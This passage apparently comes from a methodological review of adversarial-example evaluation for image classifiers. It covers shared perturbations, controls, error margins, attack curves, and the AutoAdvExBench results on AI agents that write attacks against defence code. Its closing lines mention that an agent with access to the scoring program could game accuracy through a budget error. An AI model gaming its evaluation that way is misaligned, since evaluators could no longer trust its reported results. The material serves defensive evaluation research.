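R shows how much less effective an attack is when many images must share one perturbation. Published scores give a rough estimate of R if the accuracy lost under each attack is used in place of F and V. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, a universal perturbation lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 86.0 points and per-image PGD lowered it by 95.2 points, so R was about 0.90. For the network with standard adversarial training, the losses were 1.2 and 41.5 points, so R was about 0.03. Nobody has measured R for a multi-attack.

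Joint success needs to be measured on two kinds of image lists. On random lists, J(n) can't exceed Vⁿ on average. For Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, V is about 49% at that budget, so the limit for four images is about 6%. Multi-attacks on random lists will therefore nearly always fail, whether or not it is hard for images to share a perturbation.

The evaluator should also draw lists only from pictures on which the per-image attack succeeded, and give each picture a target label that the attack reached. The ceiling is then 100% at every list size, and any decline in J(n) comes from using one perturbation for all the pictures or from a weak search. Hou and Liu's network would have about 4,100 vulnerable pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, enough for 16 separate lists of 256.

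### When a shared attack beats the ceiling

Suppose the per-image attack fools 490 of 1,000 pictures, and a shared perturbation with the same budget fools 520. R is then 1.06, which the risk inequality rules out if V is correct. A per-image attacker could have used the same perturbation on each of the 520 pictures, so the per-image attack missed at least 30 vulnerable ones.

The evaluator can find such misses even when R is below 1. If the shared perturbation fools only 200 pictures but the per-image attack failed on 15 of them, V should be at least 50.5% instead of 49%. The evaluator should add those pictures to the vulnerable set and restart the per-image attack from the shared perturbation, which might expose more. For random defences, a single lucky draw can look like a miss, so the evaluator should compare success rates averaged over many draws.

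A ratio above 1 can also come from a bug that lets the shared attack exceed its budget. The evaluator has to rule that out before attributing the ratio to the per-image attack.

### Controls

Every attack must include the defence it targets, with expectation over transformation (EOT) if the defence is random. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit beyond 100. They also tried searching within three times the budget for the first 30% of the steps, twice the budget for the next 30%, and the true budget for the rest. This lowered the measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 16.4% to 15.3%, well within the sampling error, but it requires no extra computation.

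An attack that fails on a defended system might fail on anything, so the evaluator should first show that the same settings can find a known weakness. One check is to repeat Fort's success with 160 pictures on an undefended ResNet50. A harder check plants a weakness in a copy of each hardened network:

1. Choose 64 pictures, a wrong label for each, and a random pattern P₀ within the budget.
2. Train the copy to return the wrong labels when P₀ is added, while keeping its normal answers on other pictures.
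3. Run the multi-attack on the 64 pictures without giving it P₀.

At least one solution exists, so a search that finds none is too weak. The training should include slightly altered versions of P₀, because a single memorised point could be harder to find than any natural weakness. Zhang and colleagues used the same principle for per-image attacks when they rebuilt a network's last layer.

The attack program should save its pictures without rounding, and a separate program should score them, as in Zhang and colleagues' corrected evaluation. For shared perturbations, the scoring program should also check that no pixel value differs from the original file by more than ε, and that every picture in a list carries the same perturbation, except where clipping has reduced it.

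At 16/255 and above, people should label a sample of the attacked pictures. Fort asked a lecture audience to choose from a short list of classes, which may have steered them towards the network's answer. A better test would offer all ten CIFAR-10 classes and "none of these". If most people no longer see the original class, the picture should not count as an error by the network. A smaller sample at 8/255 is worthwhile too, because some attacks change what people see even at that budget.

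Sample size limits how finely the test can compare systems. If an attack succeeds on 30% of 1,000 pictures, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 points either way. Two systems tested on separate samples of that size would need to differ by about 4 points. Testing both on the same pictures usually allows a finer comparison. Joint success has a much larger error because the unit is a list. With 32 lists and a joint success of 50%, the margin is about 17 points, so n* is only a rough figure for long lists. For universal perturbations, the evaluator should compute at least five from different starting points, because even a million test pictures would measure only the one perturbation added to them.

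### What each view predicts

| View | Per-image attack | Multi-attack on vulnerable pictures | Universal attack | Strength and resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong regions are too many to remove | Hardening may help a great deal | n* hardly falls after hardening | No clear prediction | One wrong label can hold over a wide range, and n* grows with resolution |
| Protecting each image limits sharing | V falls as training improves | No firm prediction, since V is 100% by design | F falls along with V | Protection weakens quickly above the training budget |
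| Defences should target shared perturbations | Shared training does worse than standard training | Shared training may do badly on short lists | Shared training does best at equal clean accuracy | Shared training holds up at larger budgets |
| Cleaning removes perturbations | The filter lowers V | The filter lowers n* | The filter lowers F | The filter removes fine patterns better than broad ones |

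The multi-attack separates the region-counting model from the linear one most sharply. In Hou and Liu's results, half of the pictures that the ordinary network labelled correctly had a boundary within about 1.2/255. For the network trained at 8/255, half of the pictures vulnerable at that budget had one within about 4.4/255. The L∞ version of the 1/r² rule then gives these limits at a budget of 8/255:

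ordinary network: (8 / 1.2)² ≈ 44 pictures

hardened network: (8 / 4.4)² ≈ 3 pictures

In Fort's region-counting model with ten classes, a defence that removes all but one in a million wrong regions reduces the largest batch by only six pictures. If the ordinary network's largest batch were 44 pictures, the hardened network's would be 38. A drop to single figures would be strong evidence against region counting, while a result near 38 would be equally strong evidence against the linear model. Both absolute numbers are rough. Requiring particular labels would lower them, and if any wrong label counts, overlap between the pictures' weakest directions could raise them. The predicted thirteenfold difference between the networks is therefore a better test than either number.

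No experiment can refute the per-image ceiling, because it follows from the definitions. Experiments could still undermine the practical advice to rely on per-image training. If networks with better per-image scores were often more vulnerable to shared perturbations at equal clean accuracy, as happened with Cityscapes, a defender worried about shared perturbations would be using the wrong score to choose a network.

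The case for shared training would be weaker if its advantage under universal attacks disappeared when the evaluator compared models with equal clean accuracy and used a modern attack algorithm. Its weakness on short lists of images is also only a prediction. If a multi-attack on ten random images failed as often against shared training as against standard training, the main objection to shared training would be much weaker.

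The important test of preprocessing compares each network with and without the filter, against an attacker who knows about the filter. If F and n* are no lower with the filter, or are lower only because clean accuracy also dropped, filtering adds nothing against such an attacker. The most interesting result in favour of filtering would be a lower n* with V unchanged. That would mean the filter makes perturbations harder to share between images even when it doesn't protect individual images, which a per-image test could not show.

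### A curve in place of one budget

Testing at four budgets gives four points on the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Scionis and colleagues estimated whole curves with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each picture x and return its size, d(x). Robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of pictures with d(x) greater than ε.

One attack that Scionis and colleagues use, a version of the PGD variant in AutoAttack, adjusts its perturbation limit as it runs. It uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, lowers the limit whenever it succeeds, and raises it otherwise. Different attacks do best on different images, so they keep the smallest perturbation that any attack finds for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier.

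Running every attack in full would take a lot of computation, which the researchers measured in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. They built the combinations greedily, at each stage adding the run that brought the combined result closest to the frontier per added query. They used 17 hardened networks to build the combinations and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 pictures each. At 12,000 queries per picture, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 networks under L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞.

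The improvement under L∞ was tiny because AutoAttack already scored at least 98.3% on all 13 networks, on a scale where 100% means as good as the frontier. Under L2, it scored as low as 93.7%, compared with 98.4% for the new combination. The frontier is only the best result from the attacks in the pool, so a stronger attack could still lower it. All 30 networks were adversarially trained, so the high scores don't show that these attacks would work through a random purifier.

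Scionis and colleagues also rank defences without choosing a budget. They divide the area under a network's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most robust network for each picture. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. But under L∞ they found only one pair of defences that swapped order above the usual budget, so most changes in rank must happen below it. A single average over the curve can also hide these changes, so a defender who expects perturbations of 16/255 should look at that part of the curve.

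Minimum-norm attacks would suit shared perturbations well, although Scionis and colleagues ran only per-image ones. Let D be the size of the smallest perturbation that fools every picture in a list. The attack would tighten its limit when the whole list is fooled and loosen it otherwise. One search per list would then replace separate runs at every budget. The ceiling becomes

D ≥ the largest d(x) in the list

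because the shared perturbation has to be at least big enough for the hardest picture. If an attack returns a smaller D, the per-image search for that picture was too weak. The linear model with orthogonal directions also predicts how D grows under L2. Doubling the number of pictures should raise it by about 41%, whatever the defence. A much slower rise would mean that the pictures share weak directions.

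### AI agents that attack defences

Adapting four attacks to eight systems takes skilled work, which is one reason evaluators fall back on AutoAttack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do that work. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return perturbed versions within the budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

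The benchmark has 75 defences. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and could run the code from only 46 papers. Those papers gave 51 implementations, which researchers wrote for their own use. The other 24 defences come from a self-study course, whose creators rewrote published methods to make them easy to analyse.

The agent first gets the defence to classify a picture, then makes the calculation differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to a full iterative attack. In the March 2025 results, the agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences, respectively. Unusual changes to the input were the most common obstacle at the first step, and operations without a simple gradient caused nearly all the failures at the second. Both are typical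 of preprocessing. In one case, the agent supplied a gradient that was the sum of the input pixels, which made the code run but gave the attack no useful direction.

The newest published results, from July 2025, are considerably better. A combination of the strongest agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broken almost as many of the course defences (75%) but only 13% of the research ones, so success on course exercises is a poor guide to success on real code.

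Much stronger models have since replaced these, and current agents would probably break more of the defences. The score is unlikely to reach 100%, because some adversarially trained networks really do keep more than half of their accuracy within the budget. Attacks on some of the defences have been published, and a model may have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues thought this mattered little, because giving an agent the attack paper barely helped, but stronger models may make better use of such papers.

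In the March tests, each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. At such prices, researchers could have agents attack their own defences many times before publication, and outsiders could re-test old defences whenever a better model appeared. Zhang and colleagues remarked that breaking a defence now mostly requires rigorously applying known techniques, work that agents can take over.

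Attacks that need little compute will probably lower the scores of preprocessing more than those of adversarial training. Purifiers and the multi-resolution defence had high early scores until someone attacked them properly. Against adversarially trained networks under L∞, AutoAttack already did nearly as well as Scionis and colleagues' whole pool of attacks. Neither result shows how the defences would fare against multi-attacks, which no one has yet carefully tried on a hardened network.

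Automation can also spread weak tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses a single-step attack as its main gradient-based test. A network that has collapsed during fast adversarial training can have high accuracy on such a test and almost zero against PGD. Talluri's software is more careful, and screens for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need more compute. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the software flagged did have masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked defences the software missed, and the faster of its two screening measures has been validated only on convolutional networks.

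Anyone can easily confirm a successful attack by loading the saved pictures and checking the labels and the budget. A failed attack is much harder to interpret when an agent wrote it. The failure should count as evidence of robustness only if the agent has found weaknesses planted in copies of the same system and had no access to the scoring program. With access, an agent told to minimise accuracy could succeed through a budget error like the one in the first evaluation of the multi-resolution defence.
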